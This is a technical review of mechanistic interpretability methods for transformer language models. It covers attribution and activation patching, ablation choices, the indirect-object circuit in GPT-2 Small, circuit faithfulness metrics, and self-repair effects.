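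Attention weights cause a similar error when they are saturated, meaning so close to 0 or 1 that small changes in the input barely move them. If a head chooses between two positions, its weight on the first is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the first position's attention score minus the second's. At d = 8 the weight is 0.9997. A patch that moves d to −2 lowers the weight by 0.88, to 0.12, but the gradient at d = 8 predicts a fall of only 0.003. A part that redirects most of the head's attention can therefore look irrelevant.

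Estimates of a part's total effect also fail when its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is −3.0 and the indirect effect is +2.7, for a total of −0.3. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too high, at +2.97, the estimated total is −0.03, which makes the part look a tenth as important as it is.

Nanda found that attribution patching worked well for individual heads in GPT-2 Small but badly for the whole residual stream, and thought LayerNorm was one of the main reasons. Doubling every entry of the stream leaves its normalised version almost unchanged, so the gradient attributes almost no effect to a change in the stream's own direction. But when Baroni and colleagues removed the normalisation, the accuracy of attribution patching did not significantly improve, so most of the error in the GPT-2 models they tested must come from other sources.

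Kramár and colleagues correct for saturation in patches to a query or key by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after them. To correct for cancellation, they repeat the estimate once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values. When an indirect effect that hides a direct one passes through a single layer, blocking that layer removes the indirect effect.

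They tested both corrections on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Recomputing the attention weights accounted for most of the improvement for attention heads. Blocking layers improved the estimates for a few neurons that the original method had badly underrated, including one whose direct effect was 12.2 times its total effect. Blocking helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because a near-perfect cancellation between direct and indirect effects on one prompt tends not to recur on another.

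Kramár and colleagues use even the corrected estimates only as a filter. They rank every site by its estimate and then actually patch the highest-ranked ones, which reveals any that the estimate overrated. Because this check can miss underrated sites, they also patch random groups of the remaining sites to get a statistical upper limit on the size of any missed effect.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. The technique's rules treat certain quantities as constants during the backward pass, such as the divisor in a normalisation step and the factor by which a neuron's nonlinear function scales its input. A flat spot in the nonlinear function can therefore no longer reduce a part's estimated effect to zero.

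Relevance patching and attribution patching both estimate the effects of real activation patching. On 100 pairs of indirect object prompts in eight models, relevance patching improved most on attribution patching for MLP outputs and the residual stream. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. On a subject–verb agreement task in a small Pythia model, relevance patching did about as well as integrated gradients, which needs more computation because it averages the gradient over several points between the old and new activations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) has since used relevance patching to score components when patching clean activations into corrupted runs.

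One of the available rules also treats attention weights as constants, so a part that works only by changing where a later head attends would get no credit. The S-Inhibition heads work largely in this way. A high correlation with activation patching on one task doesn't guarantee a high correlation on others, and it can't make the estimates more informative than activation patching itself.

### Why ranked lists favour late layers

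Researchers often present direct logit attribution as a list of heads or layers ranked by contribution. Such a list favours late layers because it counts only direct effects. The last MLP has no later part to act through, so apart from the rescaling, its direct effect is its whole effect. An early head can act through every later layer, and its output may be useful to those layers without pointing towards any particular token. Part D, the detector in the first made-up model, would score zero on such a list even though removing it eliminates the entire behaviour score.

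Ahmad and colleagues argue that direct logit attribution becomes less reliable with distance from the unembedding, and that this is why earlier searches for parts that compensate for an ablation found only late ones. They measured total effects instead. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a single neuron in layer 18 of 32 accounted for about half of the model's preference for the right verdict. Setting it to its value on the opposite statement reduced the combined margin for a true and a false statement from 7.78 to 3.67. But they chose candidates by the tokens that each neuron's output favours at the unembedding, so their search could also miss parts that affect the logits only through other parts.

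A high place on the list can also be misleading when a later part erases what an earlier one wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a model with four layers. They tracked how much of a head's output b remained in the residual stream r at each layer, using the ratio

(r · b) / (b · b)

The ratio is 1 if the head's output is fully present and 0 if none of it is left. For one head in the model's first layer (layer 0), the ratio stayed near 1 until layer 2, where it dropped to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the opposite direction, together removing about 91% of the first head's output. When Janiak and colleagues subtracted that output from the value input to those six heads, the ratio stayed at 0.91, which showed that the heads were cancelling the early output in response to receiving it.

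To show how this could mislead someone, they built four prompts whose most likely next token matched the direction of the early head's output. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". Direct logit attribution credited the early head with favouring "bottom" over "top". They then replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times, and the contribution credited to it barely changed. The contributions of other high-scoring heads on the same prompts changed a great deal.

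The score was calculated correctly, because the head does add that amount to the final sum. But it adds roughly the same amount whatever the prompt, and the heads in layer 2 remove most of it. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant contribution averages out, and checking the results with activation patching. They studied only one head in one small model, but McGrath and colleagues saw a related pattern in their 7-billion-parameter model. Late MLPs lowered the logit of the most likely token, and lowered it less when an ablation removed an attention layer that had been raising it.

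Comparing runs before and after an intervention avoids this mistake in some cases. If the researcher replaces the early head's output with its output on unrelated text, u · (x′_c − x_c) is close to zero, so the head is no longer on the list. If she replaces it with zero, the head still has a large direct effect, and the contributions of the layer 2 heads change with the opposite sign because those heads have less to erase.

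## What does each kind of intervention test?

A site can look important under one replacement value and unimportant under another, as the early head in that four-layer model did. To interpret a shift, a reader needs to know which run the researcher changed, what value she put in and which prompts she compared.

### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

Activation patching can go in either direction. In *noising*, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and copies in an activation from the corrupted run. If B falls, the behaviour depended on the clean activation at that site. In *denoising*, she runs the model on the corrupted prompt and copies in a clean activation. If B recovers, that activation was enough to restore the behaviour, given the rest of the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

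Suppose two parts feed an output part that adds 4 to B when fully on and nothing when off. Both inputs are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. The table gives ΔB for each patch.

| How the inputs combine | Noise part 1 | Noise part 2 | Noise both | Denoise part 1 | Denoise part 2 | Denoise both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND (output needs both) | −4 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| OR (output needs either) | 0 | 0 | −4 | +4 | +4 | +4 |
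| Sum (each input adds 2) | −2 | −2 | −4 | +2 | +2 | +4 |

Noising one part at a time identifies both parts when the behaviour needs both (an AND), but denoising one at a time does not. If either part is enough to produce the behaviour (an OR), only denoising identifies each part on its own, and a researcher who noised them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use this pattern to sort the connections inside a model. A connection belongs to an AND if it matters only under noising, to an OR if it matters only under denoising, and to a sum if it matters under both. The noising and denoising searches must be equally strict, or some sums will look like ANDs or ORs. Most automatic search methods use noising, so they find at best some of the inputs to each OR. In the models that Chen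 and colleagues studied, ORs typically joined backup paths for the same function, while ANDs often joined paths with different functions that the model needed together.

Heimersheim and Nanda give an invented example of an AND. To complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising picks out the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising picks out only the neuron, because its clean activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. A site sufficient to restore a behaviour may therefore be only the last step in the computation.

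### How the replacement value changes the shift

An ablation needs no carefully matched second prompt, but the researcher still has to choose a replacement value. Suppose a head adds 3 to B on half of the prompts in a set and 1 on the other half, and the rest of the model does not react to it. On a prompt where it adds 3, the shifts are:

| Replacement | ΔB | What the shift measures |
|---|---|---|
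| Zero | −3 | Everything the head contributes |
| Its mean over the set (2) | −1 | How far this prompt's value is from the average |
| Its value on a prompt of the other kind (1) | −2 | The difference between the two kinds of prompt |
| Its value on a random prompt from the set | 0 or −2, averaging −1 | The same departure from the average, with added spread |

Mean replacement and random replacement give the same average result here because B depends linearly on the head's output. If later parts of the model respond nonlinearly, the averages can differ.

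Zero is an arbitrary value for an activation. Wang and colleagues point out that later parts of the model may rely on a head's usual output as a constant, and they found that zero ablation gave noisy results. They instead replaced outputs with their means over prompts with three different names, such as a sentence in which Gary and Nora go to the store and Naomi buys the flowers. A mean over ordinary prompts for the task would have preserved the information that one name is repeated, because every such prompt repeats a name.

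Replacing a head's output with its mean can give later parts of the model a value they never receive in normal use. In the table, the mean is 2, which the head never writes. A value from another prompt is one the head does produce, but it carries information from that prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) saw the effect of this in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, where they tested how a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it chose correctly about a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing. When they used values from an athlete in a different sport, its accuracy was 0%, because the replacements supplied a wrong answer.

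The choice of replacement can even determine which connections a correct explanation should include. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer that a program had compiled from known code, so its true mechanism was known. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One attention head uses a connection from the input only to get the characters' positions, which are the same for every input of a given length. Zero ablation removes this information and makes the connection look necessary, while resampling from another input preserves it and makes the connection look irrelevant. Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation answer as the truth, and three automatic search methods based on resampling failed to recover it. After Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections, all three scored perfectly against the resampling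 answer.

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), tried to settle the choice by separating two kinds of damage. An ablation deletes what the part would have conveyed about the prompt. It may also mislead later parts, by making them treat the prompt as a different one or by giving them a combination of signals that they never met in training. Li and Janson call this second kind *spoofing*. To reduce it, they replace the part's output with the constant that does the least harm:

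a* = the value a that minimises the average of L(M[s ← a](x), M(x)) over the task's prompts

Here L measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the original model's. The search for the optimal replacement starts from the mean and uses gradient descent. By definition, no other replacement that is independent of the prompt can give a smaller average loss than the optimal one. Any extra loss under zero, mean or randomly resampled ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

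On the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, the median component's loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of its loss under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. By this measure, most of the loss under the three older methods came from spoofing. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from patching with matched three-name prompts, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

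However, an optimal constant can supply any information that the task needs on every prompt. Replacing a part that always signals "a name comes next" with such a constant would barely affect performance, although the model could not do the task without that signal. Optimal ablation determines which constant to use, but the researcher must still choose the prompts and decide whether to measure only information that varies across them.

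In some cases the choice of replacement makes no visible difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned to add an extra 1 to every sum. The paper reports that ablating a group of heads restored ordinary addition on 100% of examples, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value matched to each example. The logit shifts may still have differed, because accuracy is a coarse measure.

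### What the prompt pair leaves out

Patching reveals only sites that carry a difference between the two prompts. To study how a model completes "The Colosseum is in", a researcher could patch from the same sentence in Italian, which would show where the model represents the language. Patching from "The Louvre is in" would show where it handles the landmark. Neither pair would reveal the parts that detect a statement about a location, because all three prompts are statements of that kind. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow differences between prompts for exploring what each part tracks, and wide ones for confirming that a proposed mechanism is complete.

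The choice of prompt pair can greatly change the measured effect of an intervention at a single site. In GPT-2 Small, the S-Inhibition heads turn the Name Mover heads away from the repeated name. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of these four heads with their outputs on several kinds of altered prompt. The logit difference, initially 3.55, fell to 2.45 when the replacement outputs came from a prompt with the same layout but different names. It fell to −0.99 when they came from a prompt in which the first two names had swapped places, so the model favoured the wrong name. The heads convey both which name is repeated and where it first appeared, and the position has the larger effect. A researcher who had used only the first kind of prompt would have measured a shift of −1.10 instead of −4.54 and underestimated their effect.

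### Steering and weight edits

Noising, denoising and ablation all remove or restore something the model already computes. Steering and weight edits can introduce something new, so a large shift from either shows only that the site can be used to steer the model, like part Q in the first made-up model. A small shift is also limited evidence, because a different vector or edit at the same site might have produced a large one.

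For weight edits, the result also depends on which consequences the researcher checks. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, tested edits that give a model a new fact, such as who a country's prime minister is, then asked questions that need a further step, such as which party the prime minister leads. In GPT-2 XL, ROME, an established method that edits the MLP layer assumed to store the fact, achieved 61.5% accuracy on the edited facts but only 12.5% on the multi-step questions. Measuring the shift only on the edited fact would have missed this failure.

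### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small

Much of this method goes back to Wang and colleagues' 2022 study of indirect object identification. They looked for a *circuit*, a subset of the model's parts and connections that carries out a behaviour, and proposed one with 26 attention heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about the repeated name to the token after its first mention |
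| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second mention, record that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 4 | Do the same by another route, using the Previous Token heads |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Take this information to the last token and turn the Name Movers away from the repeated name |
| Name Mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Lower the logits of the names they attend to |
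| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Copy the name if the Name Movers stop working |

They found these heads by working backwards from the logits with path patching. For each head, they replaced what it sends directly to the final residual stream with its output on a matching three-name prompt, and averaged the shift in logit difference over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Patching three heads (the Name Movers) caused a large fall in the logit difference, and patching two others (the Negative Name Movers) caused a large rise. They then patched what each earlier head sends to the Name Movers' queries and found the S-Inhibition heads. They found the Duplicate Token and Induction heads by patching the inputs to the S-Inhibition heads' values, and the Previous Token heads by patching the inputs to the Induction heads' keys.

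All of these patches were noising, which can miss components that compensate for one another. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, and a new search found the eight Backup Name Movers. They also recomputed MLP outputs in every patch, so a "direct" path between two heads could pass through several MLPs whose role they did not explain.

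To test the circuit as a whole, they defined LD(C) as the average logit difference when every head outside a circuit C takes its mean value from the three-name prompts. LD(M) is the same average for the full model, and C∖K means the circuit with the set of heads K also knocked out. They used three criteria:

- *Faithfulness*: |LD(M) − LD(C)| should be small, so that the circuit performs like the model.
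- *Completeness*: |LD(C∖K) − LD(M∖K)| should be small for every subset K of the circuit, so that the two still match when both are damaged in the same way.
- *Minimality*: for every head v, there should be some K for which removing v from C∖K changes the logit difference substantially.

Completeness is needed because a faithful circuit can leave out redundant components. Suppose a model computes the answer twice in parallel and needs only one copy. A circuit containing just one copy is fully faithful. But if K is that copy, removing K from both the circuit and the model leaves the circuit unable to compute the answer, while the model still can.

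The circuit retained 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56, leaving a faithfulness gap of 0.46. Each head passed the minimality test, although for some the change was only about 1% of the original score. Completeness was harder to establish because 26 heads have more than 67 million subsets. Knocking out random subsets or whole classes of heads produced small gaps between the circuit and the model, but a greedy search for the worst subset found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit and the model can therefore behave very differently when certain heads are missing.

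Faithfulness alone does not show that a circuit is complete. A simpler circuit, which left out the Backup and Negative Name Movers and the less clear-cut Duplicate Token and Induction heads, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, smaller than that of the full circuit. Random and class knockouts showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but under the greedy search both circuits did about equally badly.

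Wang and colleagues also tested their explanation without ablating anything. If the model works by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should confuse it. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the milk. The model then preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. This supports the idea that the model detects repetition, though it doesn't show that these 26 heads are the only ones involved.

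### How far circuit scores depend on the ablation

Miller and colleagues later showed that the 87% figure depended heavily on how Wang and colleagues had ablated the rest of the model. A researcher testing a circuit must choose:

- the size of the parts, such as heads or neurons;
- whether to ablate whole parts or individual connections;
- the replacement value;
- whether to treat each token position separately;
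- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

No two of the seven earlier studies compared had made the same methodological choices. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the indirect-object circuit's score substantially, and the median was well above 100% when token positions were also kept separate. That version matches the proposed circuit most closely, because Wang and colleagues had specified both connections and positions. Replacing activations with resampled values gave lower scores than replacing them with means. Ablating at every position also lowered the scores, and some combinations of choices gave scores below 0%. Even with a fixed method, scores varied widely between prompts, so a good average could result from the circuit overshooting on some prompts and failing on others.

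In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested the same 26 heads by recording both the average score and how often the circuit chose the same name as the full model. They counted these matches separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. Their faithfulness scale runs from 0 for a fully ablated model to 1 for the intact one.

| Replacement outside the circuit | Faithfulness | Same choice when the model is right | Same choice when the model is wrong |
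|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resampled | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Optimal | 0.906 | about 100% | 10.0% |

Under mean ablation, the circuit reproduces nearly all of the model's correct answers but few of its mistakes. It seems to reproduce more mistakes under resampling, but there are only two names to choose from, so a circuit that picks the wrong name more often will match more errors by chance. Stronger evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who restored 63 combinations of head and token position that the circuit had omitted. This raised the share of reproduced errors on new prompts from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered the share of reproduced correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same size did less well. The test set contained just 225 errors in 26,000 prompts, which helps explain why the omission did not show up in the average logit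 difference.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation on the grounds that unusual activations should harm performance much more often than they help, which would make a high score unlikely to be an artefact. The paper also checks that ablating the circuit itself destroys performance. But removing parts of a model can improve performance when those parts interfere with the task. Zhang and colleagues scored another indirect-object circuit, found by an automatic method called Edge Pruning, at 1.486 under mean ablation and 1.002 under resampling. Under mean ablation, the circuit favoured the right name far more strongly than the full model does. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a related problem with zero ablation. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, one set of heads preserved accuracy well when the researchers zeroed every other head,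 yet zeroing that set alone did much less damage than zeroing the proposed circuit.

Benchmarks have since made scores easier to compare by fixing the choices. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, supply a set altered prompt for each original and always score circuits with values from that prompt. They also separate two aims that researchers had often combined under "faithfulness". One of their measures rewards circuits for performing well, while the other penalises any departure from the full model, including performing better than it does. The second is

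CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

where k is the fraction of the model's connections that the circuit retains and f(k) is its faithfulness at that size. A CMD of 0 is best. For the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, circuits built from attribution patching scored 0.03 when the search used values from the altered prompts, 0.29 when it used means and 0.30 when it used optimal constants. Random circuits scored 0.75. Mueller and colleagues expected the altered prompts to win, because the scoring used them too, so the result doesn't show that they are the best choice in general.

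Patching every connection exactly did not always produce a good circuit either. It scored 0.02 on GPT-2 Small but 0.49 on a small Qwen model. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples for this slow method, and that the effects of single connections may not predict what happens when many are removed at once. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a competition built on the benchmark did well by combining several search methods and by discarding components whose effects were unstable.

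Recent papers also use a less demanding test of completeness. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) ablates the circuit and checks that the score falls to the level of a fully ablated model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) runs only the parts outside the circuit and checks that accuracy is near zero. In Wang and colleagues' terms, this tests only the subset K = C. It would expose a second complete copy of the mechanism outside the circuit, but it could miss the kind of mismatch their greedy search found, which appeared only when particular heads were removed and the others remained.

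## Can a part matter if removing it barely moves the logits?

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Mover heads in GPT-2 Small, the logit difference fell by only 5%. That result alone would suggest that these heads barely matter, even though no other heads in the unmodified model contributed more directly to the correct name's lead.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Wang and colleagues measured every head's direct effect again after the knockout. Several heads that had raised the logit difference only slightly now raised it the most. The two Negative Name Movers, which normally lower it, lowered it less, and one of them even began to raise it. Together, these changes kept the logit difference from falling much.

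They named eight of the supporting heads Backup Name Movers, choosing those that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2% after the knockout. They called this selection arbitrary. Four of the eight attended to names and copied them much as the Name Movers do. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, and the last two attended mainly to the repeated name. "Backup" therefore describes what these heads do after one particular knockout. It doesn't show that they share a function in the intact model, or that they are held in reserve there.

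Wang and colleagues suspected the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network at each step. A model trained this way might learn to keep working when parts are missing.

### Compensation across layers

McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in their 7-billion-parameter model, which was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. In one example, they replaced the output of attention layer 18 (of 32). Attention layer 20 then contributed more to the logit of the model's most likely token, while the contributions of the other later attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

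They measured compensation by adding up the changes in what later layers contribute directly to the logit:

C = Σ_l (D′_l − D_l), over all attention and MLP layers l that come after the ablated one

Here D_l is the direct contribution of layer l in the ordinary run, and D′_l is its value after the ablation. In the earlier toy model with parts A, M and L, ablating A removes a direct contribution of 3 and C is +2, so the later parts offset two-thirds of the loss.

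McGrath and colleagues calculated C for ablating each layer on their 1,209 factual prompts. Each time, they took replacement outputs from 15 other prompts. On average, these brought the ablated layer's own contribution close to zero, but individual replacements varied a lot. For each layer, they then fitted a straight line relating the compensation to the layer's original direct contribution.

The results depended on depth. Early attention layers had large total effects but almost no direct contribution, so C had little to offset. The last layers had few layers after them that could compensate. In between, the relationship was strong, and at layer 23 the line accounted for 92% of the variance. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Past layer 13, the slope of the line was always below 1, so compensation was incomplete on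 average and the ablations still had some effect.

After ablations in earlier layers, much of the compensation came from attention layers that contributed more. After ablations at layer 23, nearly all of it came from MLPs that had been lowering the top token's logit and now lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues call this lowering *erasure*.

A small example shows how erasure and self-repair can both hide the effect of an ablation. Suppose an early part writes u to the output and a later part reacts to u.

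| Later part's rule | Output in the ordinary run | Output with the early part set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure: subtract whatever the early part wrote | u − u = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Self-repair: write nothing if the early part wrote u, otherwise write u | u + 0 = u | 0 + u = u |

The shift is zero in both cases. Under erasure, the early part has no influence on the output, whereas under self-repair it supplies the whole output until someone removes it. The later part's contribution in the ordinary run distinguishes the two cases, because it is −u under erasure and 0 under self-repair.

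### Self-repair on ordinary text

Factual prompts and whole-layer ablations might exaggerate the problem. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) used ordinary text of the kind found in training data, including a million tokens from Pythia-1B's own training set for tests on that model. They removed one attention head at a time by replacing its output with its output on unrelated text. They measured self-repair as the indirect effect, which is the change in the correct next token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If removing a head lowers its direct contribution by 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

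Most heads contribute noticeably on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda averaged over the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most. They found self-repair for many late-layer heads, across several model families and sizes. The repair was incomplete on average, so removing these heads still lowered the logit slightly.

Self-repair was also very noisy. For the same head, later parts of the model might offset almost none of the loss on one token and more than offset it on another, so that the ablation improved the prediction. One head in Pythia-410M made substantial direct contributions to the logit, but removing it changed the logit by amounts that had no clear relation to those contributions. The average rate of repair is therefore a poor guide to what will happen on a particular prompt.

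The final normalisation can do some of the repair even if no later head or MLP changes its output. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, so the normalisation scales up what remains. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the normalisation multiplies the remaining 14.5 by 1.02. The logit is then 14.79, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, and the rescaling has hidden more than half of the loss. If the score were a logit difference of 3 and the head contributed 0.5 to it, the same rescaling would leave a fall of 0.45. Rushing and Nanda scored single logits, where this effect is largest.

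The researchers replaced the output of one head in Pythia-160M and measured the normalisation scale. It shrank on 91% of the selected tokens when the replacement came from unrelated text, on 99% when it was the head's mean output, and on all of them when it was zero. Across models, they estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average in many layers. They had to cap each token's value between 0 and 100% to get this figure, and they advise treating it only as a sign that the mechanism matters. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a possible share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

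They call another mechanism *anti-erasure*. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons in the final MLP often accounted for much of the repair. When one head was removed from Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the head's direct contribution on over 40% of the selected tokens. But the neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair.

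Because of this variety, Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair unlikely to have a single clear mechanism. They also speculated that the residual stream holds a draft answer that many layers act to improve. If so, when one head fails to do a job, a later head that can do the same job would do it instead. In support, they reported that Backup Name Movers began copying names when given the residual stream that the Name Movers normally receive. As evidence against the idea, induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token did not seem to undergo repair, although this was an informal observation.

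Rushing and Nanda argue that researchers can still find circuits despite self-repair, because they only need to decide whether each part is important, and a few parts matter far more than the rest. If a head's true effect is 2 and later parts compensate for 70% of it, the measured effect is 0.6, which still stands out among heads with effects near 0.01. This argument depends on the repair being incomplete. Circuit studies usually look at one narrow task, where the repair can be almost total, as the 5% drop in GPT-2 Small shows. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge this exception, and add that differences in repair between heads could cause borderline heads to be misclassified.

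### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues have since proposed a single explanation for self-repair. They suggest that later parts already oppose the ablated part in the unmodified model, and that the ablation only removes this opposition.

They tested this on their true-or-false task, where each statement had an otherwise identical partner with the opposite truth value. The behaviour score was the mean logit of the tokens for the right verdict minus the mean logit of the tokens for the wrong one. In each of four models, they identified a "core" of one or two neurons that supported the right verdict on both true and false statements.

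An ablation overwrites a core neuron's activation with some value v. Let a be its activation on the prompt, a′ its activation on the partner prompt, and m the midpoint between the two. Ahmad and colleagues define the dose as

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

The dose is +1 if v is the original activation, 0 if v is the midpoint, and −1 if v is the partner's activation. At 0, the neuron no longer distinguishes the true statement from the false one, and at −1 it carries the signal for the wrong verdict.

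On this scale, standard ablations apply doses that the experimenter didn't choose. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so m is 3. Setting the neuron to zero applies a dose of −3 to the true statement, which takes it far beyond the partner's activation. The same ablation applies a dose of +3 to the false statement, which strengthens the signal it was meant to remove. The two doses average to 0, although neither prompt receives a dose of 0. Mean ablation can also apply a large dose when the two activations are close together. If they are 3.1 and 2.9 and the dataset mean is 3.5, the dose on the first prompt is +5.

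Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later units respond, where a unit is a single neuron or a single direction that a head or MLP writes. With the core held at a given dose, they replaced the unit's activation with its value on the partner prompt, where the core received the mirror-image dose. The resulting fall in the behaviour score is the unit's contribution E. It is positive if the unit supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. They found that

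E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant *own* is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the core's signal, and it can differ between true and false statements. The slope γ measures how strongly the unit responds to the core. They call a unit with a negative slope a *counterweight* and one with a positive slope a *relay*.

For one neuron in layer 31 of Mistral, the fitted line on true statements has own = −0.40 and γ = −0.40. It predicts a contribution of −0.80 in the unmodified model, −0.40 with the core at the midpoint, and 0 with the core at its partner's activations. The measured contributions were −0.77 in the unmodified model and +0.02 with the core at its partner's activations, so swapping the core removed a negative contribution of about 0.8. A researcher who examined this neuron only after an ablation might think it had started to compensate by supporting the verdict, when the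 change was mostly the loss of its negative contribution.

The table shows results for all four models. The share is the percentage drop in the combined score for a true and a false statement when the core took its partner's activations.

| Model | Core neurons | Core's share | Later units with a reliable slope | Counterweights | Relays | Held-out R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 52.7% | 18 of 20 | 18 | 0 | 0.91 |
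| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 53.9% | 17 of 22 | 14 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 54.9% | 14 of 16 | 9 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 56.6% | 19 of 23 | 11 | 8 | 0.65 |

The slope differed reliably from zero for 68 of the 81 units. Of the other 13, six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off and seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero.

The last column shows how well each line predicts the unit's contribution at new doses. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½. An R² of 1 would mean perfect prediction. The results are evidence against an emergency switch, which would stay off until the core's signal fell below some level, but they are weaker evidence for a straight line. Interpolating between neighbouring doses gave about a quarter of the line's error on the same points, measured by a chi-squared statistic, and a quadratic curve gave even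 less. The design also somewhat favours straight lines, because the core's activations on the two prompts are always equally far from the midpoint, which cancels some of the curvature that both prompts share.

The models' weights provide separate evidence that the coupling exists before any ablation. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which the core writes with the directions that each later unit reads. Units that aligned more closely with the core tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. Alignment predicts the size of a slope but not its sign, and it tracked the units' ordinary contributions about as well as their slopes.

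Normalisation explains little of this response. The upper limit of 4.5% mentioned earlier comes from one unit in each of three models, and none in Mistral. Rescaling also cannot turn opposition into support, because it multiplies every contribution by a positive number. The 4.5% limit does not contradict Rushing and Nanda's estimate of around 30%. Deletion tends to shorten the residual stream, but swapping in the partner's activation may not, and Ahmad and colleagues say that their check does not apply to deletions. They also scored a difference between logits, which is less sensitive to rescaling than a single logit.

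All of these results come from one kind of judgement, read from a single answer token. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so counterweights may not outnumber relays among other units. The straight line holds only for doses between −1 and +1, the range that the core's activations naturally span on each pair of prompts. Below −1, most responses level off.

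### One cause or several?

The dose account explains much of the earlier evidence. Rushing and Nanda's anti-erasure neurons behave like counterweights, since they oppose a head in the ordinary run and oppose it less once it is removed. The MLPs in the Hydra study did the same. A part that already supports the answer and supports it more after an ablation can also have a negative slope, if its *own* term is large and positive. The account could also explain some of the noise, because the same ablation delivers a different dose on every prompt.

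Ahmad and colleagues also tested their account on the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small. They swapped the outputs of two Name Movers between paired prompts and measured the response of ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. One of the Negative Name Movers had the steepest slope, −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. The other Negative Name Mover had a curved response, which became nearly straight when they added the head with the steepest slope to the swap.

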